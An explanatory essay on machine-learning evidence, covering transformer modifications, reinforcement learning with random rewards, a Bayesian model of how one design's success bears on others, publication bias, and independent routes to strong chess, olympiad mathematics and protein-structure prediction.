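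Since 2017, researchers have proposed many changes to the transformer, most of them with an experiment showing a benefit. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 of these changes in one Google codebase. They compared each with a standard transformer of 223 million parameters, generally matching the parameter count or the compute and keeping the training settings fixed.

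Most of the changes Narang and colleagues tested didn't help. Those that did were mainly small, such as a different activation function, or made the model larger or slower. Several of the other helpful changes, including two that split the network into specialised "experts", came from the same codebase the team used. The original experiments could all have been honest, and the gains could still have depended on software details that nobody thought of as part of the design.

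Fixed settings may be unfair to a design that needs different ones. Narang and colleagues tested this on the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. They tried 25 configurations and lowered its error from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the standard model's 2.182. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, and all six said it was correct. This makes simple coding errors less likely, but tuning one design doesn't rule out that some of the other 40-odd needed different settings.

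Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer ideas and models of 1.2 billion parameters (*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, 2026). They trained the unmodified model three times to see how much scores vary by chance. Of 19 modifications (the paper's count of 20 includes the baseline), seven scored within that variation, six did worse and six did better. Only two of the six improvements were statistically significant after correcting for the number of modifications tested. One of those two failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

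The choice of measure could also have changed the conclusion. Attention uses a softmax to make the weights on earlier tokens add up to one. Replacing it with a sigmoid raised prediction error by only 2.4% but lowered average benchmark accuracy by 16 points. Small experiments can miss gains that appear only at scale, and Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that such gains make up a large part of algorithmic progress.

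### Reinforcement learning or the base model?

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. It said large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason before answering, and that the model's scores rose with more training and more time to reason. It didn't publish the algorithm or the data, and hid the raw reasoning from users. Outsiders speculated that o1 relied on tree search, or on a second model that graded every step of the reasoning.

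In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe that used neither. As *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning (2026)* explains, a program rewards the model for a correct final answer and for following the required format, but does not score the reasoning that leads to the answer. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying this training directly to a pre-trained model. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, although its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the full R1, DeepSeek added stages of fine-tuning on examples, and the model reached 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for o1.

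R1 showed that a model can match o1's scores without tree search or grading individual reasoning steps, but it couldn't show how OpenAI had built o1. A model's written reasoning also may not always produce its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning (2026)* tests this by cutting the reasoning short and checking whether the answer changes. It concludes that rewarding correct answers isn't enough to make the answer depend on the reasoning.

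DeepSeek's results also suggested that the starting model mattered. Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model, scored only 47.0% on AIME after similar reinforcement learning, but 72.6% after fine-tuning on R1's answers. This raises the question of whether reinforcement learning was creating an ability or making an existing one more reliable.

Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each many attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with enough attempts. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256 independent attempts. Training that raises the 2% to 80% is very useful, but the model could already solve the problem without it. Researchers at Nvidia replied that longer training on more varied tasks did solve problems the original model had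 failed in every attempt. Both findings can be true of the training runs they studied without settling what reinforcement learning can do in general.

Shao and colleagues (2025) tested rewards that carried no information about whether an answer was correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rewards for correct answers raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 29.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. At face value, these figures suggest that almost three quarters of the gain did not depend on which answers were right.

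That depends heavily on the model. *Reasoning or Memorization? (2025)* reproduced the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but random rewards did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. Researchers have proposed several explanations:

- Memorisation. MATH-500 may have been in Qwen's training data, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that training brings out answers the model has already seen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox (2026)* found only marginal gains on LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems. The same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that the model was mostly learning the expected format.
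- The training algorithm. Random rewards should favour no answer on average. But the algorithm limits, or "clips", how far each update can change the model, and Shao and colleagues suggest that this favours whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen, those habits happen to work well on mathematics.
- The model's accuracy. A model that is usually right produces fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce, so the training does less damage.

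*Exploration vs Exploitation (2025)* also cites experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement. The starting score can be misleading too. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, putting the official chat template around the question sharply lowered the untrained Qwen models' scores, so a gain measured from those lower scores would partly be recovery from a bad prompt.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that none of these explanations is complete. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised answers can't fully explain the results. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pre-training and one from shortly afterwards, when it had begun training on more selective data. Both received the same responses with the same random rewards. When the earlier checkpoint had written the responses, it never finished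 above 9.5%, while the later checkpoint's best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%. Since the responses and rewards were the same, the difference had to come from the model that was learning.

The 80% needs some care, though, because the later checkpoint gained only 4.5 points on average over 16 runs. One run gained 66.5 points, so the other 15 gained about 0.4 on average. With the later checkpoint's own responses, the average gain was 13.7 points and depended less on luck. Choosing the best run afterwards uses the right answers, even though the reward contains no information about them.

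As of October 2026, the dispute is still open. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and found no single explanation for all the results. In the studies they cover, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions, close to the 75.9% it reached with none reversed. At 50%, where the rewards are on average unrelated to correctness, it learned nothing. Yet a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points from equally uninformative rewards. If a new reward method raises one Qwen model's score, the gain may therefore be due to Qwen, and the method's developers would need to try random rewards and other base models to find out.

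## How much should one design's success raise confidence in other designs?

In the invented test with four designs, B, C and D could each still pass or fail after A passed. But A's pass can raise our confidence in them, because a task that one design can do may be one that many can do. How much it should change our confidence depends on what else people tried and how hard they tried it. In some cases, A's pass should make us less confident in B.

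### Two kinds of task

Suppose a task is either broad, in which case each design works with probability 0.8, or narrow, in which case each works with probability 0.1. Before any results are known, the probability that the task is broad is 0.3. Anyone who seriously tries a design finds out whether it works. If we already know whether the task is broad or narrow, learning whether one design works doesn't change the probability that another does. The numbers are invented, and most of these assumptions can be relaxed later.

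Before any result, a design works with probability

$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.31.$$

Evidence $E$ changes the probability $q$ that the task is broad, according to Bayes' rule:

$$q = \frac{0.3\,P(E \mid \text{broad})}{0.3\,P(E \mid \text{broad}) + 0.7\,P(E \mid \text{narrow})}.$$

An untried design then works with probability $0.8q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.7q$.

Suppose a laboratory tries one design and it succeeds. A design succeeds with probability 0.8 if the task is broad and 0.1 if it is narrow, so $q$, the probability that the task is broad, rises from 0.3 to $0.24/0.31 = 0.774$. The next design then works with probability $0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.774$, or about 0.64, roughly double the 0.31 before the first success.

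Suppose laboratories seriously tried ten designs, and we learn only that at least one succeeded. That outcome is practically certain on a broad task, but it is also likely on a narrow one, where its probability is $1 - 0.9^{10} = 0.651$. The probability that the task is broad is therefore $q = 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.651) = 0.397$, and an eleventh design has about a 0.38 chance of success.

If exactly one of the ten designs succeeded, the probability of that result is $10 \times 0.8 \times 0.2^9 \approx 0.000004$ on a broad task and $10 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^9 = 0.387$ on a narrow one. The task is therefore almost certainly narrow, and the eleventh design's chance of success falls to about 0.10.

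The last case accounts for how hard each design was tried. One design had a serious attempt and succeeded. The other nine failed, but their builders tried them so lightly that a workable design would have succeeded only 5% of the time. A light attempt therefore succeeds with probability $0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.04$ on a broad task and $0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$ on a narrow one. The probability of these ten results is $0.8 \times 0.96^9 = 0.554$ if the task is broad and $0.1 \times 0.995^9 = 0.096$ if it is narrow. The probability that the task is broad is then $q = 0.713$, and an eleventh design, tried seriously, works with probability 0.60.

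| What we know | Chance of this if broad | Chance of this if narrow | Probability that the task is broad | Next design works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 0.300 | 0.31 |
| One design tried, and it succeeded | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.774 | 0.64 |
| At least one of ten succeeded | 1.000 | 0.651 | 0.397 | 0.38 |
| Exactly one of ten succeeded | 0.000004 | 0.387 | 0.000005 | 0.10 |
| One success, nine light failures | 0.554 | 0.096 | 0.713 | 0.60 |

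The headline "System can do the task" would be true in each of the last four rows. But depending on the failures and effort behind the success, confidence in an untried design should rise from 0.31 to as much as 0.64 or fall to as little as 0.10.

Two unreported failures are enough to outweigh one success. A serious attempt that succeeds multiplies the odds that the task is broad by $0.8/0.1 = 8$, and one that fails multiplies them by $0.2/0.9$, or about 0.22. After one success and one failure, the next design's probability of success is 0.40, still above its starting value. After one success and two failures, it is 0.20, which is below the starting value.

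Light failures count for much less. Each one multiplies the odds by $0.96/0.995 = 0.965$, and it would take 59 of them to cancel one success. They are also weak evidence about the designs that failed, since each of the nine neglected designs still has a 0.59 chance of being workable, almost the same as an untried design.

### Which conclusions depend on the numbers?

The prior of 0.3 is the most arbitrary number in the model. The first four rows of this table change only that number. The last row replaces the two kinds of task with a continuous range of success rates from 0 to 1, all equally likely beforehand.

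| Prior chance of a broad task | No result | One tried, one success | At least one of ten | Exactly one of ten | One success, nine light failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Any rate equally likely | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

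The order of the cases and the direction of each change are the same in every row. This must be true in the two-case model, because an untried design becomes more likely to work exactly when the evidence is more probable on a broad task than on a narrow one, and that comparison does not depend on the prior.

The size of the change depends on the prior. Someone who starts at 0.1 should more than double their estimate after a single success, while someone who starts at 0.8 should raise theirs only slightly. Two forecasters can therefore change their estimates by very different amounts after the same result without either making a mistake, but both estimates should move in the same direction.

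The number of failures needed to cancel out one success depends on the assumed success rates. If designs work only 40% of the time on a broad task, canceling out a success takes four serious failures instead of two. Exactly one success in ten still lowers the estimate, from 0.19 to 0.11.

### Failures nobody reports

To judge how much one design's success should raise confidence in others, a reader has to know how many attempts failed, but researchers in many fields tend not to publish failures. Rosenthal (1979) gave this problem its usual name in *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results*. If an effect doesn't exist, about 5% of studies will still find one at the usual threshold for significance. In the extreme case Rosenthal describes, journals contain only those 5%, and the other 95% lie in file drawers at the laboratory. Publication bias is the wider term for selection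 effects in which a study's outcome influences whether anyone publishes it.

Rosenthal also proposed a way to calculate how many unpublished studies it would take to overturn a published finding. Critics objected that it assumed those studies would average no effect. If journals prefer positive results, the unpublished studies should tend to contradict the finding, so fewer would be needed to overturn it. In the two-case model the equivalent number is two, but the hidden failures there affect only what we should expect of other designs, not the published finding itself.

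Measuring how much research goes unpublished requires a list of studies made in advance. Franco and colleagues (2014) had such a list because they followed experiments from a single funded programme in the social sciences. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) reports that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published and 60 points more likely to be written up. Much of the filtering therefore happened before any paper reached a journal.

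Another approach is to remove the filter by using registered reports, which are studies that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. Scheel and colleagues compared 71 of these with 152 ordinary psychology papers. They found positive results in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports, according to Lee (2026) in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*. Some of that gap could come from researchers choosing the format for riskier hypotheses, but it seems too large for that to explain all of it.

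Machine learning has few such lists. The best study of its unreported failures, McGreivy and Hakim's *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), covers only the use of neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than conventional software. It found 82 articles that compared the two on speed or the amount of computation required. Seventy-six reported that the neural network did better, and four that it did worse.

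A high success rate alone doesn't prove bias, since the networks might be better. To test for bias, McGreivy and Hakim looked at 60 articles on a type of network that specialists know to be slower than conventional solvers for these problems. Only 8% of these articles mentioned speed or the amount of computation needed in the abstract, compared with 80% of the 76 articles claiming a win. Only 12% of the 60 mentioned either one anywhere. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence, but not proof, of biased reporting. They also reran ten of the winning comparisons against stronger conventional software, and the conventional software won seven, so some failures had been published as successes.

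These reporting rates affect how much we can infer when we hear of no failures. Suppose nine serious attempts failed, and each failure had the same independent chance of becoming public. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a study in which 48% of negative antidepressant trials reached publication. At that rate, the chance of hearing about none of the nine failures is 0.3%, so hearing of none would be good evidence that they never happened. At the 12% rate from the fluid-flow articles, the chance is about a third, so hearing of none would tell us little. The true rate may be even lower than 12%, because that figure covers only researchers who published something.

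Some outlets publish negative results. *Position* (2024), which argues that machine learning should publish more of these results, mentions a workshop named "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!". But companies now build most of the systems that make headlines, and they have commercial reasons to keep their failures private.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the runs behind released models took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest can't simply be read as spending on failed designs, since it also paid for things like machine-written training data and successful small experiments. Still, outsiders see almost none of the long search that led to the released models.

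A reader who doesn't know the number of attempts can average over the possibilities. Suppose one serious attempt and ten seemed equally likely before the announcement, and the laboratory would announce a success in either case. The probability that an untried design would work is then 0.45. This is below 0.51, the midpoint of 0.64 (for one attempt) and 0.38 (for ten), because ten attempts are more likely than one to lead to an announcement.

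### Variants and relatives

Sometimes outsiders do manage to count the hidden attempts. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there before it released Llama 4. A developer that can test many variants and publish only the best score will get a flattering one, even if the variants are equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. (Several of them work at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard. Their estimates of the usual gain are also inconsistent, with about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.)

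Those 27 variants came from one developer preparing one release, and probably shared most of their design choices. If one of them couldn't do some task, the others probably couldn't either, so it would be wrong to enter them in the model as 27 separate designs.

A simple way to allow for this is to assume that two related designs have the same outcome with probability $s$, and otherwise succeed or fail independently. For a hybrid that keeps many of the layers of a successful transformer, $s$ might be 0.5. If the transformer's success is the only result, the hybrid works with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.64 = 0.82$, compared with 0.64 for an unrelated design. If nine unrelated designs had also seriously failed, the hybrid's probability would be $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.55$, compared with 0.10 for an unrelated design. One success among many failures can therefore raise confidence in close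 relatives of the successful design while lowering it for all other designs.

Failures can also be correlated. If the nine failed designs were so alike that all had to fail together, they count as one failure. The estimate for an unrelated eleventh design is then 0.40, which is above the starting point, rather than the 0.10 it would be after nine independent failures. A long list of failures is much weaker evidence against an unrelated design if every failed design had the same weak component.

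Automated searches come closer to a full record, because the software logs every experiment. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a system of AI agents to propose and train new linear-attention architectures. Of 1,773 designs with 20 million parameters, 1,350 beat DeltaNet, an existing design, and passed the other checks. The team retrained about 150 of these at 340 million parameters, and 105 achieved results that the team calls state of the art. It then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters, and all five had a higher average score than DeltaNet, though one led by only 0.07 points.

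The 76% success rate is good evidence that there are many workable designs close to DeltaNet, but hardly any evidence that a text diffusion model would work. The main reason is that the system made each new design by modifying one of the ten best so far, with four others as references. Xu and colleagues also had a language model trace where the ideas came from, and it attributed about half of them to published research. The bar for success was also low, since a design only had to improve somewhat on DeltaNet at a very small size, and the agents had already rejected some proposals before training.

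*Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025) describes another search, which trained 1,062 machine-proposed architectures with up to 350 million parameters. Some beat comparable transformer and Mamba-2 models on six of nine common tasks. The number of attempts is again known, but the models were small.

Attempts can be related even without a common parent design if the same person or model proposes them. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, worried that shared habits of reasoning would confine a search to a small part of the design space. They therefore gave each of their 16 agents, all copies of GPT-6 Astra, a background in a different discipline, such as Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems. Without those backgrounds, the search stopped improving early. Attempts by 16 copies of one model therefore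 probably provide less evidence than 16 independent attempts. The same may be true of attempts by 16 laboratories whose staff read the same papers, although nobody has measured that.

### Successes with help

Two successes are independent evidence if, for a given kind of task, the second team's chance of success did not depend on the first team's system. In the two-case model, a third design has a 0.78 probability of success after two independent successes.

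A design trained on another system's outputs is different. Call the first system the teacher and the second the student. K2-Horizon was partly a student in this sense, because it learned from demonstrations by two other developers' models. Let $c$ be the chance that the teacher's outputs are enough to make the student succeed, whatever the kind of task. If they are not, the student has the usual chance of 0.8 or 0.1. Its success then multiplies the odds of a broad task by

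$$\frac{c + 0.8(1-c)}{c + 0.1(1-c)}.$$

With no help, $c = 0$ and the factor is 8, the same as for any serious success. With $c = 0.5$, the factor is 1.64 and confidence in an unaided third design is 0.69. With $c = 0.9$, the factor is only 1.08 and confidence in the third design is 0.65, barely above its value of 0.64 after the teacher's success alone.

The student's success still shows that its design can do the task when a teacher is available. With the same help, an untried design would also have a good chance of success, about 0.97 when $c = 0.9$. But the teacher has to exist first, so the budget should include the resources needed to build it. Counting the student as a second route to the capability would leave out those resources and suggest that the student's design could have succeeded without a teacher.

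Teams also learn from each other in ways that weaken the evidence less. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the leaders can pick up ideas from publications and rumours, study how a rival's model behaves, or learn that something is possible. Borrowing a method makes two designs more closely related. A team that learns only that the task is possible, then seriously tries its own design, provides independent evidence, because the news affected whether it tried, not whether its design worked. But such news probably leads many teams to try, so the failures have to be counted too.

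## Have different designs reached the same capability?

A second design's success at a task is strong evidence that many different designs can do it, but only if the second design didn't build on the first. Chess, contest mathematics and protein structure are good places to check this because each has a public measure of performance and a fairly good record of which systems learned from which. In all three fields, several designs have reached a high level, but far fewer did so independently.

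### Chess: two lines that merged

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Its designers wrote by hand the evaluation function, which scored positions using over 8,000 features. The machine's 480 chess chips examined about 200 million positions per second using alpha-beta search, which abandons a line of play once it is provably worse than another.

For the next twenty years, chess programs improved a great deal but kept this basic design. Stockfish, the open-source program that won a leading engine championship in 2016, still added up weighted, handmade features such as pawn structure and king safety.

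AlphaZero, the self-play program descended from AlphaGo, used a different design in 2017. Silver and colleagues report that it examined 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, and that it overtook Stockfish after four hours of training (with 5,000 of Google's AI chips generating the games). Many specialists had believed that alpha-beta search was inherently better for chess. AlphaZero used none of the older programs' features, games or evaluations, so its success was almost entirely independent of theirs, although both designs search ahead and score the positions they reach.

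These lines of design then merged. In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that could replace the handmade evaluation, but kept the alpha-beta search. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network learned from evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth and made the program about 90 Elo points stronger. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (June 2021) announced that Stockfish's newest network had learned from the data of Leela, an open-source project built on AlphaZero's method.

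Stockfish 16.1 dropped the handmade evaluation in 2024. *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post that quotes Stockfish's documentation, puts it about 250 points behind the network. The networks in Stockfish 18, released in 2026, were trained on Leela's evaluation data for over 100 billion positions. Stockfish, which now dominates engine tournaments, therefore combines a search descended from Deep Blue's with an evaluation learned from a descendant of AlphaZero. This means Stockfish and Leela no longer count as two independent successes, as they did in 2019.

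### Chess without search

Every program described so far searched ahead, so strong chess might still have required search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion move values and would have taken a single machine about 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the values. During play, the model scores each legal move once and picks the best, without searching ahead.

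On the chess site Lichess, the model earned a rating of 2895 against humans in blitz, a fast form of chess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs it did much worse. Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament among the programs themselves:

| Program | Searches during play | Learned from | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | Yes | Self-play | 2858 |
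| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | Other engines' evaluations | 2711 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | Self-play | 2470 |
| Leela, value network only | No | Self-play | 2418 |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | Stockfish 16's evaluations | 2299 |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | Self-play | 1992 |

The comparison is rough because the other programs could see the game's history and the transformer could not. Still, a gap of 412 points means the transformer would score only about 8.5 points in 100 games against its teacher. It has reached the capability if that means playing blitz against people at grandmaster level, but not if it means matching Stockfish.

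Stockfish, the teacher, also helped during play. In easily won positions, the transformer tended to switch between winning plans without finishing the game. So when it gave each of its top five moves a more than 99% chance of winning, the program checked them with Stockfish and, if its evaluation agreed, played Stockfish's choice. This can't explain how the model reached winning positions, but it means that the system people played against sometimes used an engine that searches.

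Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a strong program to copy and is unlikely to end up much better than that program. They copied Stockfish 16, whose network was itself trained with another program's help. They say it learned from an earlier Stockfish, but according to the Stockfish 16 release notes, it learned from Leela's data. If the release notes are right, the transformer's knowledge of chess comes largely from Leela's self-play, by way of Stockfish 16.

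Leela itself is better evidence that a program can play well without searching. Its value network, which estimates who will win, outrated the transformer by 119 points in the tournament without learning from Stockfish. Leela has since moved to transformers too. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the networks in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Leela's developers, beat theirs at a similar size with less computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a later one, BT4, and describes it as grandmaster-level when it simply plays the move its policy network prefers. (The match reported there, 5–0 against a human rated above 2100, is too weak a test to establish that.)

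However, these networks learned from games in which Leela did search. Strong chess evidently doesn't require search during play, but every strong player without search learned from something that searched.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems worth seven points each. AI systems have approached it in two ways. Some write formal proofs in a language such as Lean, which lets software check every step. Others write proofs in ordinary language, as students do, and someone has to mark them.

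Systems using formal proof were the first to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four problems and scored 28 points, which is silver-medal standard, but they needed two to three days.

A year later, natural-language systems reached gold. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think had solved five problems for 35 points, with IMO coordinators marking its answers by the same criteria as the students'. OpenAI had announced the same score two days earlier. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the two systems solved the same five problems and missed problem 6. That could mean the systems were closely related, but it could equally mean that problem 6 was very hard, as only five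 students had a perfect score that year.

Formal provers did about as well. *Aristotle* (Achim, Best and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Harmonic that reached gold level on the same problems. An informal reasoning model outlines a possible proof, and a search program builds the formal version step by step. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) writes whole proofs instead. It proved five of the 2025 problems, three of them only on the setting that uses the most compute, and 121 of 155 from earlier Olympiads. Human experts had translated the 2025 problems into formal statements for it, help that student contestants don't get.

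Because these systems appeared within months of each other, none of them could have learned much from the others' Olympiad answers. Their results are therefore better evidence that several routes work than results from systems built years apart would be. But neither Google nor OpenAI has published its training data, so we can't tell how much the natural-language systems owed to earlier formal work. The routes also overlap, since every system here contains a language model and Aristotle's search depends on a model that reasons informally. So the Olympiad results are evidence that language models can reach gold with or without a proof checker, but they don't show whether a system without a language model could.

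In July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced a perfect 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a score that only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) also reports that Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four other models and found that they all scored 42. However, according to the Romanian news site Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), the IMO's organisers marked only the Huawei and Xiaohongshu answers, while AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked those of the other four models, one of which was also from Anthropic.

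| Year | System | Reported result | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 of 42 | No official marking of AI entries until 2025 |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 of 42 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's model | 35 of 42 | Announced by OpenAI itself |
| 2025 | Aristotle | Gold level | Proof-checking software |
| 2025 | Seed-Prover | Five of six problems | Proof-checking software |
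| 2026 | Huawei's Celia, Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 of 42 | IMO organisers, according to Jurnalul |
| 2026 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 of 42 | Claude-based agents, in an investor's test |

ByteDance took part in 2025 at the organisers' invitation, but five checked proofs aren't an official score. The 2026 results add even less to the count of different designs. Even if all six perfect scores are correct, the announcements give too little detail about the systems to establish how many designs they represent.

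### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Predicting that shape from its amino acid sequence was an open problem for decades, until DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did it more accurately than any earlier method in 2020.

AlphaFold 2 has several parts designed specifically for proteins. It first lines up the protein's sequence with those of related proteins. Positions that tend to mutate together across these relatives are often in contact in the folded shape. The network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and revises it with "triangle updates", which compare entries three at a time. For example, if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.

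ESMFold, from 2023, replaces the related sequences with ESM-2, a language model that learned from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. This works particularly well for "orphan" proteins, which have few or no known relatives. But ESMFold keeps the table of pairs, so it changes only part of AlphaFold 2's design.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, went further. Their model, built at Apple, has no related sequences, no table of pairs and no triangle updates, only fairly standard transformer blocks. It works like an image generator. During training, the team mixes a known structure $x$ with random noise $\varepsilon$,

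$$x_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\varepsilon,$$

and the network learns to predict the direction from noise to structure, $x - \varepsilon$. To fold a new protein, it places the atoms at random and moves them in small steps along the predicted directions. AlphaFold 2's successor, AlphaFold 3, also generates structures from noise, but it keeps the table of pairs.

Wang and colleagues compared the models on two benchmarks, the 183 proteins of CAMEO22 and a 70-protein subset of the harder CASP14. The figures below are average TM-scores, which measure how closely the predicted overall shape matches the real one, with 1 as a perfect match.

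| Model | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | 0.803 | 0.611 |

SimpleFold's larger model achieves 97% of AlphaFold 2's score on CAMEO22 but only 85% on CASP14. It performs about as well as ESMFold, scoring higher on one benchmark and lower on the other, with the same median score on CASP14. The three designs have therefore reached similar accuracy on the easier proteins in CAMEO22, but AlphaFold 2 remains well ahead on the harder ones in CASP14.

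SimpleFold's training data makes its independence from earlier systems doubtful. The largest model was trained on about 160,000 experimentally measured structures and almost 9 million predicted by earlier systems, so under 2% of the total was experimental. A later training stage used a smaller, higher-quality set that was about 37% experimental. The predicted structures came from databases of AlphaFold and ESM predictions, and Wang and colleagues kept mainly those to which the earlier systems had assigned high confidence scores. SimpleFold also runs every new sequence through ESM-2 before predicting its structure.

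SimpleFold therefore shows that a network without triangle updates can fold proteins well when it is trained on millions of examples produced by systems that have them. To find out whether a general-purpose transformer could have solved the problem before those systems did, someone would need to train one on the 160,000 experimental structures alone. It might do nearly as well as SimpleFold, or it might fail badly.

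A model trained on other models' predictions can still outperform them at some tasks. Proteins move, and SimpleFold can generate several plausible shapes for one sequence. Without extra training, its estimates of how much different proteins flex had a correlation of 0.44 with physical simulations, compared with 0.10 for AlphaFold 2. AlphaFlow is a version of AlphaFold 2 retrained to generate shapes in a similar way. After both were tuned on simulations, AlphaFlow reached 0.48 and SimpleFold reached 0.45.

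### What each design owed to earlier systems

| System | Design | Level reached | Dependence on earlier systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Handmade evaluation, alpha-beta search | Beat the world champion | No stronger program to learn from |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Network trained by self-play, tree search | Beat Stockfish without losing a game | None in its data |
| Stockfish with a network (2020 onwards) | Small network, alpha-beta search | Dominates engine tournaments | Older search, and Leela's data since 2021 |
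| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer (2024) | Network without search | Grandmaster level against humans, well below Stockfish | Stockfish produced every training value |
| AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Formal proof | Silver | No earlier medal-level system |
| Gemini Deep Think and OpenAI's model (2025) | Natural-language proof | Gold | Unknown, because the training data is unpublished |
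| Aristotle and Seed-Prover (2025) | Formal proof, built step by step or written whole | Gold level; five of six problems | Lean's existing tools, and human translation of the problems for Seed-Prover |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | Related sequences, pair table, triangle updates | 0.845 on CASP14 | No system of similar accuracy to learn from |
| ESMFold (2023) | Protein language model, pair table | 0.701 on CASP14 | Parts of AlphaFold 2's design |
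| SimpleFold (2025) | General-purpose transformer blocks | 0.720 on CASP14 | Over 98% of training structures predicted by earlier systems, plus ESM-2 |

On a generous count, four routes have succeeded in chess, two or three in mathematics and three in protein structure. If we count only routes whose data can be shown not to derive from an earlier successful system, there are two in chess, one in protein structure and at least one in mathematics, possibly more if the natural-language systems were as independent as they appear. Most of the later designs learned from earlier successful systems, so their success should only slightly raise confidence that a new design could succeed without that help.

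### Does the record carry over to broad ability?

These results may be irrelevant to today's AI, because perhaps many designs can handle any one task but almost none can handle everything. Chess and protein folding are single tasks, while the systems with broad ability in language and software all come from one family, large language models that use attention in at least some of their layers. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that AlphaZero's method mastered three games, but each trained network mastered only one, and a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. A language model can translate a letter and repair a program with the same weights.

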